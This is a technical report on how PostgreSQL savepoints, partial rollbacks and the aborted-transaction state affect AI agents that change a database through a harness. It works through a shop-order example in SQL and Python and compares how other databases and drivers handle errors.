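# Savepoints for undoing single steps in AI agents' database tasks

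## What transactions, savepoints and agent tool calls are

A savepoint is a named mark inside a database transaction. A program can later discard the changes it made after the mark and keep those it made before. Programmers have used savepoints for decades to recover from errors partway through a job. In this report, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running one operation after another. Agents have an even greater need for savepoints because they often change a database in many small steps that they choose as they go, and some of those steps fail.

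### Transactions, connections and autocommit

A transaction is a group of database statements that take effect together or not at all. The textbook case is a bank transfer. Gray, McJones and colleagues, in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, their 1981 account of an experimental IBM database, write it out as a short program: subtract the amount from one account, add it to another, insert a record in a history file, report success. If the program stopped after the subtraction, the money would have left the first account and arrived nowhere. So the programmer puts one command before the statements to begin the transaction and one after them to commit it, and the database guarantees that all of them count or none do. It also guarantees that a computer failure cannot lose the effects of a completed transaction, and that transactions running at the same time behave as though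 they ran one after another. (PostgreSQL gives that last guarantee in full only at its strictest isolation setting, which is not the default.)

In PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, BEGIN opens a transaction. COMMIT ends it and makes its changes permanent. A plain ROLLBACK, also called a full rollback, ends it and discards every change since BEGIN.

Each transaction belongs to one connection, the session over which a client program sends statements to the database server and receives results. A connection carries at most one transaction at a time, and no other connection can see the changes until the commit. Appwrite's *Transactions*, a vendor's guide to PostgreSQL, compares an open transaction to a private draft that COMMIT publishes all at once. The comparison fits reading better than writing, because PostgreSQL locks the rows that a transaction has changed, and any other transaction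 that tries to change them has to wait.

If a program sends a statement without a BEGIN, PostgreSQL runs it in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* documentation calls this default autocommit. The name causes some confusion because many client libraries also have an autocommit switch. Llewellyn (2023) asked about this on PostgreSQL's mailing list, in *Who adds the "start transaction" and "commit" to the intended SQL statement*, and Christophe Pettus replied that some client libraries insert BEGIN and COMMIT themselves when the switch is off. The switch setting isn't sent to the server. A builder therefore needs to know the client library's settings, as well as the agent's SQL, to tell whether the agent's statements share a transaction.

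### Compensation, and where savepoints came from

A full rollback removes a mistake without trace, but no command can undo a transaction once it has committed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) held that only further transactions can alter the effects of a committed one, and he named these compensating transactions. Compensation is a new operation that reverses the effect of a committed one. For example, if a payroll run underpays someone, a second run pays the difference. Somebody has to work out how to reverse each kind of step, and until the compensation runs, other programs can read the wrong data and act on it.

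Gray's example is a travel agent who arranges flights, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a complete transaction with a different company, so if the customer cancels, the agent has to cancel the bookings one by one. Gray proposed that each step should record the name and parameters of its compensating transaction in a log that the user can read. If no reversal existed, he suggested, the compensating transaction might send a person a request for help. He also distinguished what he called real actions, such as a machine dispensing cash, which cannot be undone. A system should delay these until the transaction commits.

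Savepoints let a program undo steps that have not yet been committed. Gray and his colleagues explained them with the example of a ticket agent who books a journey of several flights, one screen at a time. Most systems then committed updates after every message. If a later flight was full, the ticket agent had to delete the earlier bookings by hand, unless the application kept its own undo records or delayed all updates until the last step. Handling recovery in the application complicated the program, and it could fail because no locks protected the data between steps.

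System R offered a save point before and after each screen. When a flight was unavailable, the program could go back to the most recent save point that still suited everyone and continue from there. It committed only when the whole ticket was complete. A modern database agent has a similar design, with a language model in place of the ticket agent. However, a System R save point could also store up to 64 kilobytes of the application's own data, including the program's variables and the contents of the screen, so the program could restore its own state too. A PostgreSQL savepoint can't store such data, so rolling back to one leaves the model's information about the task unchanged.

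System R used save points internally to make each complex SQL statement all-or-nothing, but application programs written in SQL, the language most databases accept, could not set one. Gray and colleagues called this an unsolved problem of language design. In the same year, Moss (1981), in *Nested Transactions*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, described a more general scheme in which a transaction contains subtransactions that can fail without making the whole transaction fail. Moss credited the idea to Davies in 1973 and the first comprehensive design to Reed in 1978, and tested his own design only in simulation. (Gray used "nested transactions" differently, to mean steps whose effects outsiders can see before the whole task commits, and which therefore need compensation.) Savepoints entered the SQL standard in its 1999 edition, by which time many products already had them, according to Eisenberg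 and Melton in *SQL:1999, formerly known as SQL3*. PostgreSQL added them in January 2005. Until then, according to PostgreSQL's *Release 8.0* (2005), the only way to recover from a failed statement inside a transaction was to abort the whole transaction.

### The model, the harness and the tool call

A language model produces text. It cannot open a database connection or run a statement. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does both.

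The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the task, a description of the tools it may use and the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, a call might name a tool for running SQL and supply the text of an UPDATE statement. The harness checks the request and runs it over its database connection. It then adds the result, such as a set of rows, a count of changed rows or an error message, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which proposes the next call. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or the number of calls.

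The transaction belongs to the harness's connection, so a harness that takes a fresh connection for every tool call cannot keep one transaction open across several calls. The model's only information about the database comes from the results it receives. If the harness rolls back work without reporting it to the model, the model will continue to base its plans on rows that no longer exist.

### An order for three units

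Suppose a shop keeps its stock and orders in PostgreSQL. It has 2 units of item A and 10 of item B. A constraint, which is a rule the database enforces on every change, forbids negative stock. Order numbers come from a sequence, a database counter that returns the next number on request.

```sql
CREATE SEQUENCE order_numbers START 501;

CREATE TABLE stock (
  item      text PRIMARY KEY,
  quantity  integer NOT NULL CHECK (quantity >= 0)
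);
CREATE TABLE orders (
  order_id  bigint PRIMARY KEY DEFAULT nextval('order_numbers'),
  customer  text NOT NULL
);
CREATE TABLE order_lines (
  line_id   bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id  bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES orders,
  item      text NOT NULL,
  quantity  integer NOT NULL
);

INSERT INTO stock VALUES ('A', 2), ('B', 10);
```

A customer wants 3 units of A or, failing that, 3 units of B. The agent tries A first and makes three tool calls, with one statement in each:

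```sql
-- Step 1: create the order; the sequence supplies number 501
INSERT INTO orders (customer) VALUES ('Lee') RETURNING order_id;

-- Step 2: add a line for 3 units of A
INSERT INTO order_lines VALUES (9001, 501, 'A', 3);

-- Step 3: take 3 units of A out of stock
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'A';
```

Steps 1 and 2 succeed. Step 3 would leave A's stock at −1, so PostgreSQL rejects it with error 23514. begriffs' *errcodes appendix*, a copy of PostgreSQL's table of error codes, lists this code as `check_violation`, an integrity constraint violation. The rejected statement changes nothing, so A's stock is still 2, but order line 9001 now records an order for three units, more than the shop has.

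A sensible agent would have checked the stock before it started, but the update could still fail. Another customer may buy the last units after the agent looks, and the database checks the constraint only when the update runs. Many errors in longer tasks are also harder to foresee than this one.

If the three steps share a transaction, the harness can **roll back everything**. Order 501 and its line disappear, stock is at 2 and 10, and the agent starts again with B. This works well for such a short task, since the agent has to repeat only one insert.

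The cost rises quickly with the length of the task. About 97 percent of transactions succeeded in the experience of Gray and his colleagues, and nearly all the others failed because of wrong input or because the user cancelled. That figure describes whole transactions in 1970s programs and is no estimate for AI agents, but it will do to show the arithmetic. Let each step succeed with probability $p$, independently of the others. An agent that starts again from the beginning after every failure must run on average

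$$\frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p}$$

steps to finish a task of $n$ steps. An agent that repeats only the failed step needs $n/p$. With $p = 0.97$, a task of 20 steps takes about 28 attempts with full restarts and about 21 without. At 50 steps the averages are roughly 120 and 52. A more reliable agent narrows the gap (at $p = 0.99$ the 50-step averages are 65 and 51) but does not close it.

These numbers are only a rough guide, because real failures are not independent, and an error like the one in step 3 will recur every time the agent repeats the statement. They also leave out a problem specific to agents. A conventional program that restarts will run the same statements again, but a model may choose different ones and fail to reproduce good work from its first attempt.

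**Autocommit leaves a half-finished order.** Steps 1 and 2 are already permanent when step 3 fails. The database now holds order 501 with a line for 3 units of A, and every other connection can see it. A program that prints packing lists might pick it up within a second. The agent can only compensate, by deleting or changing line 9001 or by cancelling the order. That is easy enough for one stray line, but if the harness crashes first or the model reaches its tool-call limit, the wrong line stays until somebody notices it.

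**Return to a savepoint.** The steps again share a transaction, and the harness sets a savepoint before each one. After the error, it rolls back to the savepoint before step 2, which removes line 9001 but keeps order 501. The agent then adds a line for 3 units of B, subtracts 3 from B's stock and commits. Other connections can never read the line for A. They see a single change, from no order to a complete order for B with 7 units of B left in stock.

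After an error, PostgreSQL rejects further ordinary commands in the transaction, so the harness has to roll back at least part of it. How far back to go is a separate decision. Rolling back to the savepoint before step 3, the step that failed, would have been wrong because that savepoint comes after the insertion of line 9001, and the order would have kept its line for three units of A.

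## What a PostgreSQL savepoint restores and what it leaves changed

Three commands control savepoints in PostgreSQL. `SAVEPOINT step_2` sets a mark named step_2 in the open transaction. `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_2` is a partial rollback, which discards every change since the mark and leaves the transaction open. `RELEASE SAVEPOINT step_2` removes the mark but keeps the changes, which still have to be committed with the transaction. All three commands need a transaction opened with BEGIN, so they don't work under autocommit. The rest of this section describes PostgreSQL 18 and PostgreSQL 19, which was released on 19 November 2026 according to TecAdmin's *PostgreSQL 19 Released*.

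### The order, statement by statement

In the shop example, the agent supplied line number 9001 itself. Most real schemas take such numbers from a sequence, as the shop already does for its orders, and the difference matters after a rollback. So the shop adds a second sequence:

```sql
CREATE SEQUENCE line_numbers START 9001;

ALTER TABLE order_lines
  ALTER COLUMN line_id SET DEFAULT nextval('line_numbers');
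```

The agent takes Lee's order again, starting from the original tables, and the harness sets a savepoint before each step. The comments number the statements and show what they return.

```sql
BEGIN;                                                      -- 1
SAVEPOINT step_1;                                           -- 2
INSERT INTO orders (customer) VALUES ('Lee')
  RETURNING order_id;                                       -- 3: 501
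SAVEPOINT step_2;                                           -- 4
INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity)
  VALUES (501, 'A', 3) RETURNING line_id;                   -- 5: 9001
SAVEPOINT step_3;                                           -- 6
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'A';  -- 7: error 23514
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_2;                               -- 8
INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity)
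  VALUES (501, 'B', 3) RETURNING line_id;                   -- 9: 9002
SAVEPOINT step_3;                                           -- 10
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'B';  -- 11
COMMIT;                                                     -- 12
```

The next table shows the data as the agent's own connection would read it after each statement. Until statement 12, queries from any other connection return no order and stock levels of 2 and 10.

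| After statement | Orders | Order lines | Stock of A, B | Savepoints | Last line number issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 BEGIN | none | none | 2, 10 | none | none |
| 2 SAVEPOINT step_1 | none | none | 2, 10 | step_1 | none |
| 3 INSERT order | 501 | none | 2, 10 | step_1 | none |
| 4 SAVEPOINT step_2 | 501 | none | 2, 10 | step_1, step_2 | none |
| 5 INSERT line for A | 501 | 9001 (3 of A) | 2, 10 | step_1, step_2 | 9001 |
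| 6 SAVEPOINT step_3 | 501 | 9001 (3 of A) | 2, 10 | step_1, step_2, step_3 | 9001 |
| 7 UPDATE fails | not readable | not readable | not readable | step_1, step_2, step_3 | 9001 |
| 8 ROLLBACK TO step_2 | 501 | none | 2, 10 | step_1, step_2 | 9001 |
| 9 INSERT line for B | 501 | 9002 (3 of B) | 2, 10 | step_1, step_2 | 9002 |
| 10 SAVEPOINT step_3 | 501 | 9002 (3 of B) | 2, 10 | step_1, step_2, step_3 | 9002 |
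| 11 UPDATE stock of B | 501 | 9002 (3 of B) | 2, 7 | step_1, step_2, step_3 | 9002 |
| 12 COMMIT | 501 | 9002 (3 of B) | 2, 7 | none | 9002 |

Statement 8 makes the transaction usable again after the error. It removes line 9001 and the savepoint step_3 but keeps the savepoint step_2, so if the line for B also failed, the harness could roll back to step_2 again and try something else. The sequence is not rolled back, so the replacement line gets number 9002 even though line 9001 no longer exists.

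PostgreSQL also accepts other spellings of these commands. The word SAVEPOINT is optional after ROLLBACK TO and RELEASE, although the SQL standard requires it, and the optional word TRANSACTION may follow ROLLBACK. A harness that checks only the first two words of the model's SQL therefore cannot distinguish `ROLLBACK TRANSACTION TO step_2`, a partial rollback, from `ROLLBACK TRANSACTION`, a full one.

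### The stack rules

A transaction's savepoints form a stack, but a program can return to any of them, not just the newest. According to PostgreSQL's *ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT* (2026), returning to a savepoint destroys every savepoint set after it and keeps the savepoint itself for later use. If the harness had sent `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_3` straight after statement 8, it would have received an error because step_3 no longer existed, and the transaction would have gone back into the aborted state. A harness that keeps its own list of savepoints has to remove them from the list whenever PostgreSQL destroys them.

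If a program reuses a savepoint name, the SQL standard requires the database to destroy the older savepoint. PostgreSQL instead keeps the older savepoint but hides it until the program releases the newer one. In an example from PostgreSQL's *SAVEPOINT* documentation page, a program inserts row 1 and sets a savepoint, inserts row 2 and sets a second savepoint with the same name, then inserts row 3. Rolling back to that name leaves rows 1 and 2. The program then releases the newer savepoint and rolls back to the name again, which leaves only row 1.

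Without the release between the two rollbacks, the second would return to the newer savepoint again and change nothing. A harness that names every savepoint `before_step` and rolls back twice without releasing the newer savepoint will therefore undo only one step. Distinct names such as `step_1` and `step_2` avoid the problem and make the trace easier to read.

RELEASE SAVEPOINT removes the named savepoint and all later ones. According to PostgreSQL's *RELEASE SAVEPOINT*, the changes made since the named savepoint then belong to whatever enclosed it, either an earlier savepoint or the transaction itself. No command can return to a released savepoint. If the harness had released step_2 as soon as line 9001 was in the table, it could have returned only to step_3 or step_1 after the stock update failed. Returning to step_3 would have kept the wrong line, and returning to step_1 would have removed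 order 501 along with the line.

Releasing a savepoint does not make the changes made after it visible to other connections, and rolling back to an earlier savepoint still discards them. In PostgreSQL's example, a program inserts 1, sets sp1, inserts 2, sets sp2, inserts 3 and releases sp2. The next statement fails. Because the release moved value 3 into the scope of sp1, the program can now save only value 1, by rolling back to sp1. If it had kept sp2, it could have rolled back to sp2 and saved value 2 as well.

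A program cannot release a savepoint while the transaction is in the aborted state; it has to roll back first. It does not need to release savepoints before COMMIT, which closes any that are still open.

### Why no command undoes only a middle step

Suppose another customer, Kim, orders one unit of A and one of B:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders (customer) VALUES ('Kim') RETURNING order_id;  -- 502
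SAVEPOINT line_a;
INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity) VALUES (502, 'A', 1);
SAVEPOINT line_b;
INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity) VALUES (502, 'B', 1);
```

Kim then decides against A. The agent would like to discard the line for A and keep the line for B, but none of the available commands does that:

| Command | Line for A | Line for B |
|---|---|---|
| ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT line_b | kept | discarded |
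| ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT line_a | discarded | discarded |
| RELEASE SAVEPOINT line_b | kept | kept |
| RELEASE SAVEPOINT line_a | kept | kept |

Rolling back to a savepoint discards everything done after it, whether or not the later steps were related to the earlier ones. PostgreSQL does not track dependencies between steps. The two lines in Kim's order are independent, but the stock update in Lee's order made sense only with the order line.

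The agent can still get the result it wants in two ways. It can roll back to line_a and insert the line for B again, which requires repeating one statement here but might require repeating twenty in a longer task. Or it can leave the savepoints alone and delete the line for A with an ordinary DELETE in the same transaction. This is safer than compensation after a commit, but somebody still has to work out everything the unwanted step changed, including any changes by triggers, which are functions the database runs automatically when a row changes.

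### The subtransaction tree

Each SAVEPOINT command starts a subtransaction. As PostgreSQL's *Subtransactions* describes, subtransactions can start inside other subtransactions, forming a tree with the top-level transaction at its root.

A subtransaction gets its own transaction identifier only when it first tries to write. PostgreSQL first assigns identifiers to any parents that lack them, so a parent always has a lower number than its children. It caches up to 64 open subtransaction identifiers per connection, a limit that affects performance. Each version of a row on disk stores the identifier of the transaction or subtransaction that wrote it.

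With made-up identifiers, and no other connection writing at the same time, Lee's order looks like this just before the commit:

```text
top-level transaction (740)
└── step_1 (741)             order 501
    ├── step_2 (742)         line 9001, for A         ABORTED
    │   └── step_3           failed stock update      ABORTED
    └── step_2, new (743)    line 9002, for B
        └── step_3, new (744)    stock of B reduced to 7
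```

The tree contains step_2 twice because the partial rollback created a new subtransaction instead of reopening the old one. According to PostgreSQL's *The Transaction System*, developers' notes kept with the source code, the server aborts every subtransaction from the newest back to the named one, then creates a new one with the same name. The savepoint therefore still exists after the rollback. The server records subtransaction 742 as aborted, and later queries skip any row that 742 wrote, so the server does not have to find and erase line 9001.

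The rows a subtransaction writes become durable only if it and all its ancestors commit. Line 9002 is kept only if 743, 741 and 740 all commit. When the final COMMIT runs, PostgreSQL records the top-level transaction and its surviving subtransactions as committed. If the top-level transaction aborts, perhaps because the harness loses its connection, every subtransaction aborts with it, including those the harness had released.

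The tree also explains the problem with Kim's order. The subtransaction for line B is a child of the one for line A, and aborting a parent aborts its children. Releasing line_a before setting line_b would have made the two subtransactions siblings, but that would not have helped, because PostgreSQL has no command to abort a subtransaction after its release.

According to a comment in PostgreSQL's *subtrans.c*, the source file that manages the record of each subtransaction's parent, the server needs this record only for open transactions and clears it at startup instead of recovering it after a crash. An agent therefore cannot resume from a savepoint after a server restart.

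Some subtransactions start without a SAVEPOINT command. PL/pgSQL, PostgreSQL's language for stored functions, has no savepoint commands, but PostgreSQL starts a subtransaction for each PL/pgSQL block that has an exception handler. A tool that calls a function with such blocks can create many subtransactions that don't appear in the harness's list of savepoints.

### Subtransactions are not independent transactions

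Some databases, such as Oracle, offer autonomous transactions, which are inner transactions that stay committed even if the outer transaction later rolls back. Lane (2025) wrote in a mailing-list reply, *Re: Nested Stored Procedures*, that PostgreSQL did not have them yet. He suggested opening a second session through dblink, an extension that lets one session send statements over another connection, but called this method ugly and inefficient.

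The difference matters when an agent keeps notes in the database. Suppose the agent had inserted a row into a log table after statement 5 to record that it was trying item A. Statement 8 would have removed this row along with line 9001, even if the agent had set and released a savepoint around the log entry. To keep the row, the harness has to write it over a second connection, in a separate transaction.

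A second connection cannot see order 501 until the first one commits, so a log table with a foreign key to orders would reject the entry. The second connection will also wait if it tries to change a row that the first has locked. If the harness waits for that statement before continuing on the first connection, neither will finish. PostgreSQL won't detect this deadlock, because it only detects transactions waiting for each other's locks, and here the first connection is waiting for the harness. A timeout on the second connection is the simplest protection.

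If a model sends BEGIN inside an open transaction, PostgreSQL issues a warning and leaves the existing transaction unchanged, without creating an inner one. If the model later sends COMMIT to end the supposed inner transaction, PostgreSQL commits the whole task so far and removes every savepoint. The remaining steps then run under autocommit unless the client library opens another transaction.

### What a partial rollback restores

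A partial rollback reverses four kinds of change that the connection has made since the mark:

- Rows in tables. Inserted rows disappear, deleted rows return and updated rows get their old values back. The same applies to rows that a trigger or function changed while a statement ran.
- Schema changes. PostgreSQL keeps the definitions of tables as rows in its own system tables, so most commands that create, alter or drop a table or an index are transactional. If the agent adds a column after the mark, the rollback removes it. A few commands, such as CREATE DATABASE, cannot run inside a transaction at all.
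- Settings. The SET command changes a parameter of the session, such as the time zone or the list of schemas in which PostgreSQL looks for a table. SET LOCAL does so for the current transaction only. According to PostgreSQL's *SET*, rolling back to an earlier savepoint cancels both.
- Table and row locks. A transaction normally holds its locks until it ends. As PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* sets out, the server immediately releases locks acquired after a savepoint when a program rolls back to it.

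A rollback to a savepoint can remove settings that a harness relies on for safety. Suppose the harness limits each statement to five seconds with `SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '5s'`, but does so after the first savepoint. Rolling back to that savepoint cancels the limit without a warning, and the model's next query could run for an hour. Settings meant to last for the whole task belong between BEGIN and the first savepoint.

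Releasing the locks is mostly helpful, since an agent that abandons a step stops blocking other people. But the agent also loses its claim on the rows. If it subtracts 3 units from B's stock and then rolls back to a point before the subtraction, another customer could buy 8 units before the agent tries again, and the second attempt would then fail.

A partial rollback undoes only the connection's own changes. At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, read committed, each new statement sees whatever other transactions have committed by then. B's stock may therefore be lower after the rollback than when the harness set the savepoint. If the new plan depends on a number the agent read earlier, the agent should read it again, preferably with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, which locks the row against changes by other transactions.

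### What a partial rollback leaves changed

According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a rollback never makes a number returned by `nextval` available again. Sequences work this way so that transactions drawing numbers at the same time don't have to wait for one another. If a rollback did free the number, PostgreSQL would have to hold up every other order until it knew whether the first would commit. The same page rules out using sequences to get numbers without gaps. If the law requires unbroken invoice numbers, the shop needs another method, such as a counter in an ordinary table. A rollback does restore that counter, but transactions have to queue for it.

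The session's memory of the last number also survives. The function `currval` returns the number that the session most recently drew from a sequence, and programs often use it to refer to the row they have just inserted. Directly after statement 8 it returns the number of a row that no longer exists:

```sql
SELECT currval('line_numbers');                         -- 9001
SELECT count(*) FROM order_lines WHERE line_id = 9001;  -- 0
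```

The model may also still have 9001 in its conversation. Using RETURNING with each insert, as the statements above do, at least gives the model the right number for the replacement.

The function `setval`, which moves a sequence to a chosen number, is more dangerous. Other transactions see the change immediately, and no rollback undoes it. If an agent tries to close the gap by setting `line_numbers` back to 9000 while other customers are ordering, the sequence will issue numbers that are already in use, and those customers' inserts will fail on the primary key. A harness can prevent this by denying the agent's database role the UPDATE privilege on the sequence, which `setval` requires. The role needs only the USAGE privilege to call `nextval`.

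A cursor is a named query whose rows a program fetches a portion at a time. If the program opens a cursor before a savepoint and fetches from it after the savepoint, rolling back to the savepoint does not move the cursor back. In PostgreSQL's example, a cursor covers the values 1 and 2. The program sets a savepoint, fetches 1 and rolls back to the savepoint. The next fetch returns 2.

An agent that works through a long list with a cursor can silently lose data when it rolls back. Suppose it fetches customers 1 to 100, changes their records, meets an error and rolls back to the savepoint before the batch. The rollback undoes the changes but doesn't move the cursor back, so the next fetch returns customers 101 to 200. No later step will repeat the lost changes unless the harness moves the cursor back or has kept the rows it fetched.

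Rolling back to a savepoint also closes any cursor that the program opened after the savepoint, but it does not reopen one that the program closed. If running the cursor's query caused the error, the cursor stays unusable even after the rollback has recovered the transaction. The rollback does undo any table changes that the cursor's query made through functions since the savepoint. An agent can page through a table more safely with ordinary queries that select rows above the last key it finished, because the harness can store that key and return to it.

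Advisory locks are locks on numbers whose meaning the application decides. For instance, a shop might decide that whoever holds lock 501 may work on order 501. PostgreSQL's transaction-level advisory locks behave much like ordinary locks. Its session-level advisory locks are independent of transactions, so a rollback neither releases a lock the program took nor restores one it released.

Retries can leave a session-level lock held because PostgreSQL counts each time the session takes it. If a step takes lock 501, fails and runs again after a partial rollback, the session has taken the lock twice, and one unlock at the end doesn't release it. The lock then stays held until the session ends, which can be long after the agent has finished if the harness returns the connection to a shared pool. Transaction-level locks avoid this problem and suit most agent tasks.

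Rolling back to a savepoint also doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the transaction, such as sending e-mails, making payments, writing files, sending requests to other services, or committing rows over a second connection. These are the real actions that Gray wanted systems to delay until the commit. Another reason to wait is that a sequence may restart from its earlier value if the server crashes before the commit. PostgreSQL's documentation therefore cautions against using a sequence number outside the database until the transaction that drew it has committed. If an agent e-mails Lee "your order number is 501" before the commit and the server then crashes, the shop could give number 501 to someone else.

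## What happens after a failed statement and how agents get it wrong

When the stock update in Lee's order failed, PostgreSQL discarded that statement's changes and also stopped accepting ordinary statements on the connection. The transaction was now in the aborted state. Until the harness sends a full or partial rollback, the server answers every ordinary statement, however correct, with error code 25P02 and the same message:

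```text
ERROR:  current transaction is aborted, commands ignored until end of transaction block
```

The server still accepts COMMIT but keeps none of the transaction's work. *ERROR* (2023), an explanation by the PostgreSQL consultancy CYBERTEC, describes this message as by far the most common one people see when using transaction blocks.

### What puts a transaction into the aborted state

Any error that the server raises inside an open transaction has this effect, whether it is a violated constraint, a misspelt keyword, a timeout, a deadlock or a mistake in a query that only reads. Agents often guess at column names in an unfamiliar schema, and one wrong guess in a SELECT blocks the transaction, even if it already holds twenty successful inserts.

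Errors that arise before a statement reaches the server leave the transaction usable. If the harness refuses a DROP TABLE because of its own policy, the next statement will work, but if the server refuses it because the role lacks permission, the next statement will fail. The model may see almost the same message in both cases. Warnings and UPDATEs that match no rows don't abort a transaction either.

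A failed statement can undo the work of earlier ones because PostgreSQL marks a whole transaction or subtransaction as aborted instead of erasing its rows. Suppose an UPDATE fails after changing 500 of 1,000 rows. Those 500 new row versions carry the same identifier as the rows from earlier statements in the same subtransaction, so the server cannot invalidate one group and keep the other. It aborts everything back to the most recent savepoint, or the whole transaction if there is no savepoint.

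The same error code therefore covers two different situations. Without a savepoint, order 501 was lost when the update failed, and a later ROLLBACK only ends the failed transaction. With savepoints, order 501 and line 9001 still exist, but nobody can read them until a partial rollback makes the transaction usable again. PostgreSQL's tutorial, reproduced in begriffs open source's *tutorial-transactions.txt*, describes ROLLBACK TO as the only way to regain control of the transaction without rolling back everything.

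A model could easily miss that option because the error message mentions only the end of the transaction block. *Transactions management*, a guide to the widely used Python driver Psycopg, advises programmers who get the error to call `rollback()`, which undoes the whole transaction. *U124*, an entry in the monitoring company pganalyze's catalogue of log messages, also recommends ROLLBACK. This is sound advice for a program without savepoints, but an agent that follows it in Lee's order needlessly discards order 501.

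Leaving the transaction in the aborted state doesn't help either, because the server immediately releases the locks acquired since the most recent savepoint but keeps the earlier ones. While an agent stops to think or a harness waits for a person's approval, the transaction can keep blocking other customers even though it accepts no work. PostgreSQL's activity view lists such a connection as "idle in transaction (aborted)".

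### Reading the transaction status

The harness can read the transaction state directly instead of inferring it from error messages. After PostgreSQL finishes processing a client's message, it sends a ReadyForQuery reply containing a one-letter transaction status. *protocol-message-formats.txt*, begriffs open source's copy of PostgreSQL's protocol documentation, defines the letters. Most drivers are built on libpq, PostgreSQL's C client library, or offer something similar to its status function. *Connection Status Functions*, another page copied by begriffs open source, gives libpq's names for the statuses.

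| Letter | Name in libpq | Meaning | When it applies in Lee's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | PQTRANS_IDLE | No transaction block is open | Before BEGIN and after COMMIT |
| T | PQTRANS_INTRANS | A transaction is open and usable | After statements 1 to 6 and 8 to 11 |
| E | PQTRANS_INERROR | The transaction is in the aborted state | After statement 7, the failed stock update |

The library has two further values, for a statement still in progress and for a broken connection. In Psycopg the check takes one line:

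```python
from psycopg.pq import TransactionStatus

conn.info.transaction_status == TransactionStatus.INERROR   # True after statement 7
```

Some drivers expose the letters directly. A PostgreSQL driver for the language Clojure, documented on cljdoc, has a `status` function that returns `:I`, `:T` or `:E`. The driver stores the letter from the server's last reply, so calling `status` sends nothing to the server. In a failed transaction, a test query such as `SELECT 1` would fail with 25P02.

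The status letter E doesn't show whether a savepoint exists, and T doesn't show whether the transaction is the original or a new one that has replaced it. With Psycopg's default settings, the first statement after a full rollback opens a new transaction, so the letter returns to T even though order 501 is gone. The harness therefore has to keep its own list of savepoints and record every full rollback and commit.

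### MySQL, Oracle and SQL Server continue after the same error

PostgreSQL is unusual here. Bytebase's *ERROR 25P02*, a database-tool vendor's guide to the error, contrasts it with MySQL and SQL Server, which it describes as silently rolling back the failing statement and letting the transaction continue. "Silently" is misleading, because both databases do return the error to the client. Oracle also undoes only the failed statement. The comparison holds for ordinary errors such as a violated constraint, but there are exceptions:

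| Database | After a constraint violation | What COMMIT then keeps | An exception to know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Refuses ordinary statements | Nothing | A partial rollback rescues the work before a savepoint |
| MySQL with InnoDB tables | Continues | The earlier steps | A deadlock rolls back the whole transaction |
| Oracle | Continues | The earlier steps | A deadlock, too, undoes only the statement |
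| SQL Server, default setting | Continues | The earlier steps | With XACT_ABORT on, most errors roll back the whole transaction |

Suppose the agent ignores the failed stock update and sends COMMIT. MySQL, Oracle or SQL Server would save the order, including a line for three units of A that the shop doesn't have. PostgreSQL would save no order. Its aborted state is inconvenient for an agent trying to continue, but it prevents a program that overlooks an error from saving only part of its work.

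Models have presumably learned from SQL written for all of these databases, so it is not surprising when a plan assumes the MySQL behaviour. Client settings also affect what happens after an error. In a 2005 mailing-list message, Bruce Momjian showed the same session twice in psql, PostgreSQL's command-line client. First, he entered a nonsense statement inside a transaction, and the `SELECT 1` that followed failed with the aborted-transaction message. He then turned on psql's ON_ERROR_ROLLBACK option, which sets a hidden savepoint before each statement, and the same `SELECT 1` and the COMMIT succeeded.

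The PostgreSQL driver for Java has a comparable setting, `autosave`. According to EDB's *JDBC properties for setting rollback scope*, the default is `never`. In `conservative` mode, the driver sets a savepoint for each query but rolls back to it only for a few rare errors, such as a cached statement whose result type has changed. EDB, which sells its own variant of PostgreSQL, also offers a server mode, off by default, in which an error undoes only the failed statement. An agent tested through one client may therefore behave differently through another, even with the same database and SQL.

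### Why COMMIT can discard the work without an error

In the aborted state, COMMIT acts like ROLLBACK and discards all the transaction's changes, including those made before the savepoints. It raises no error. The only sign of failure is the command tag, a short text that the server returns when a command finishes. According to PostgreSQL's *COMMIT* documentation, a successful commit returns the tag `COMMIT`, and a commit in an aborted transaction returns `ROLLBACK`. The SQL standard calls for an exception instead.

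A program that equates "no error" with "saved" will get this wrong. Momjian's session from 2005 shows the server answering COMMIT with ROLLBACK, and attempts to change this have since failed. In *Return ERROR on COMMIT instead of silently ROLLBACK*, Cramer (2020) submitted a patch that would have made the failure visible. Lane, one of PostgreSQL's main developers, doubted that such a change would be accepted, and in March 2021 the project returned the patch with feedback. In March 2026 Lane committed a documentation change by David G. Johnston that adds an explanation of the behaviour to the command's reference page. PostgreSQL (2026) lists no incompatible change in version 19 that alters the behaviour.

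Drivers can convert the tag into an error, but a builder shouldn't assume they do. In a mailing-list message of May 2025, Cramer wrote that most drivers remember the earlier error and report it at COMMIT. In 2020 the pgjdbc project made its Java driver raise an exception whenever a commit turned into a rollback. According to a release announcement carried by Postgres Pro, the developers soon withdrew the change because it broke existing programs, and rescheduled it for version 42.3.0.

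In the 2020 discussion, Cramer observed that a driver can handle the problem fairly easily when the program calls `conn.commit()`, because the driver then knows that a commit is under way. It is harder when the program sends COMMIT as ordinary SQL, as a general-purpose SQL tool for a language model does.

A short test shows what an installed driver makes available. This one uses Psycopg:

```python
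with psycopg.connect(dsn, autocommit=True) as conn:
    conn.execute("BEGIN")
    try:
        conn.execute("SELECT 1/0")
    except psycopg.Error:
        pass
    cur = conn.execute("COMMIT")
    print(cur.statusmessage)        # ROLLBACK
```

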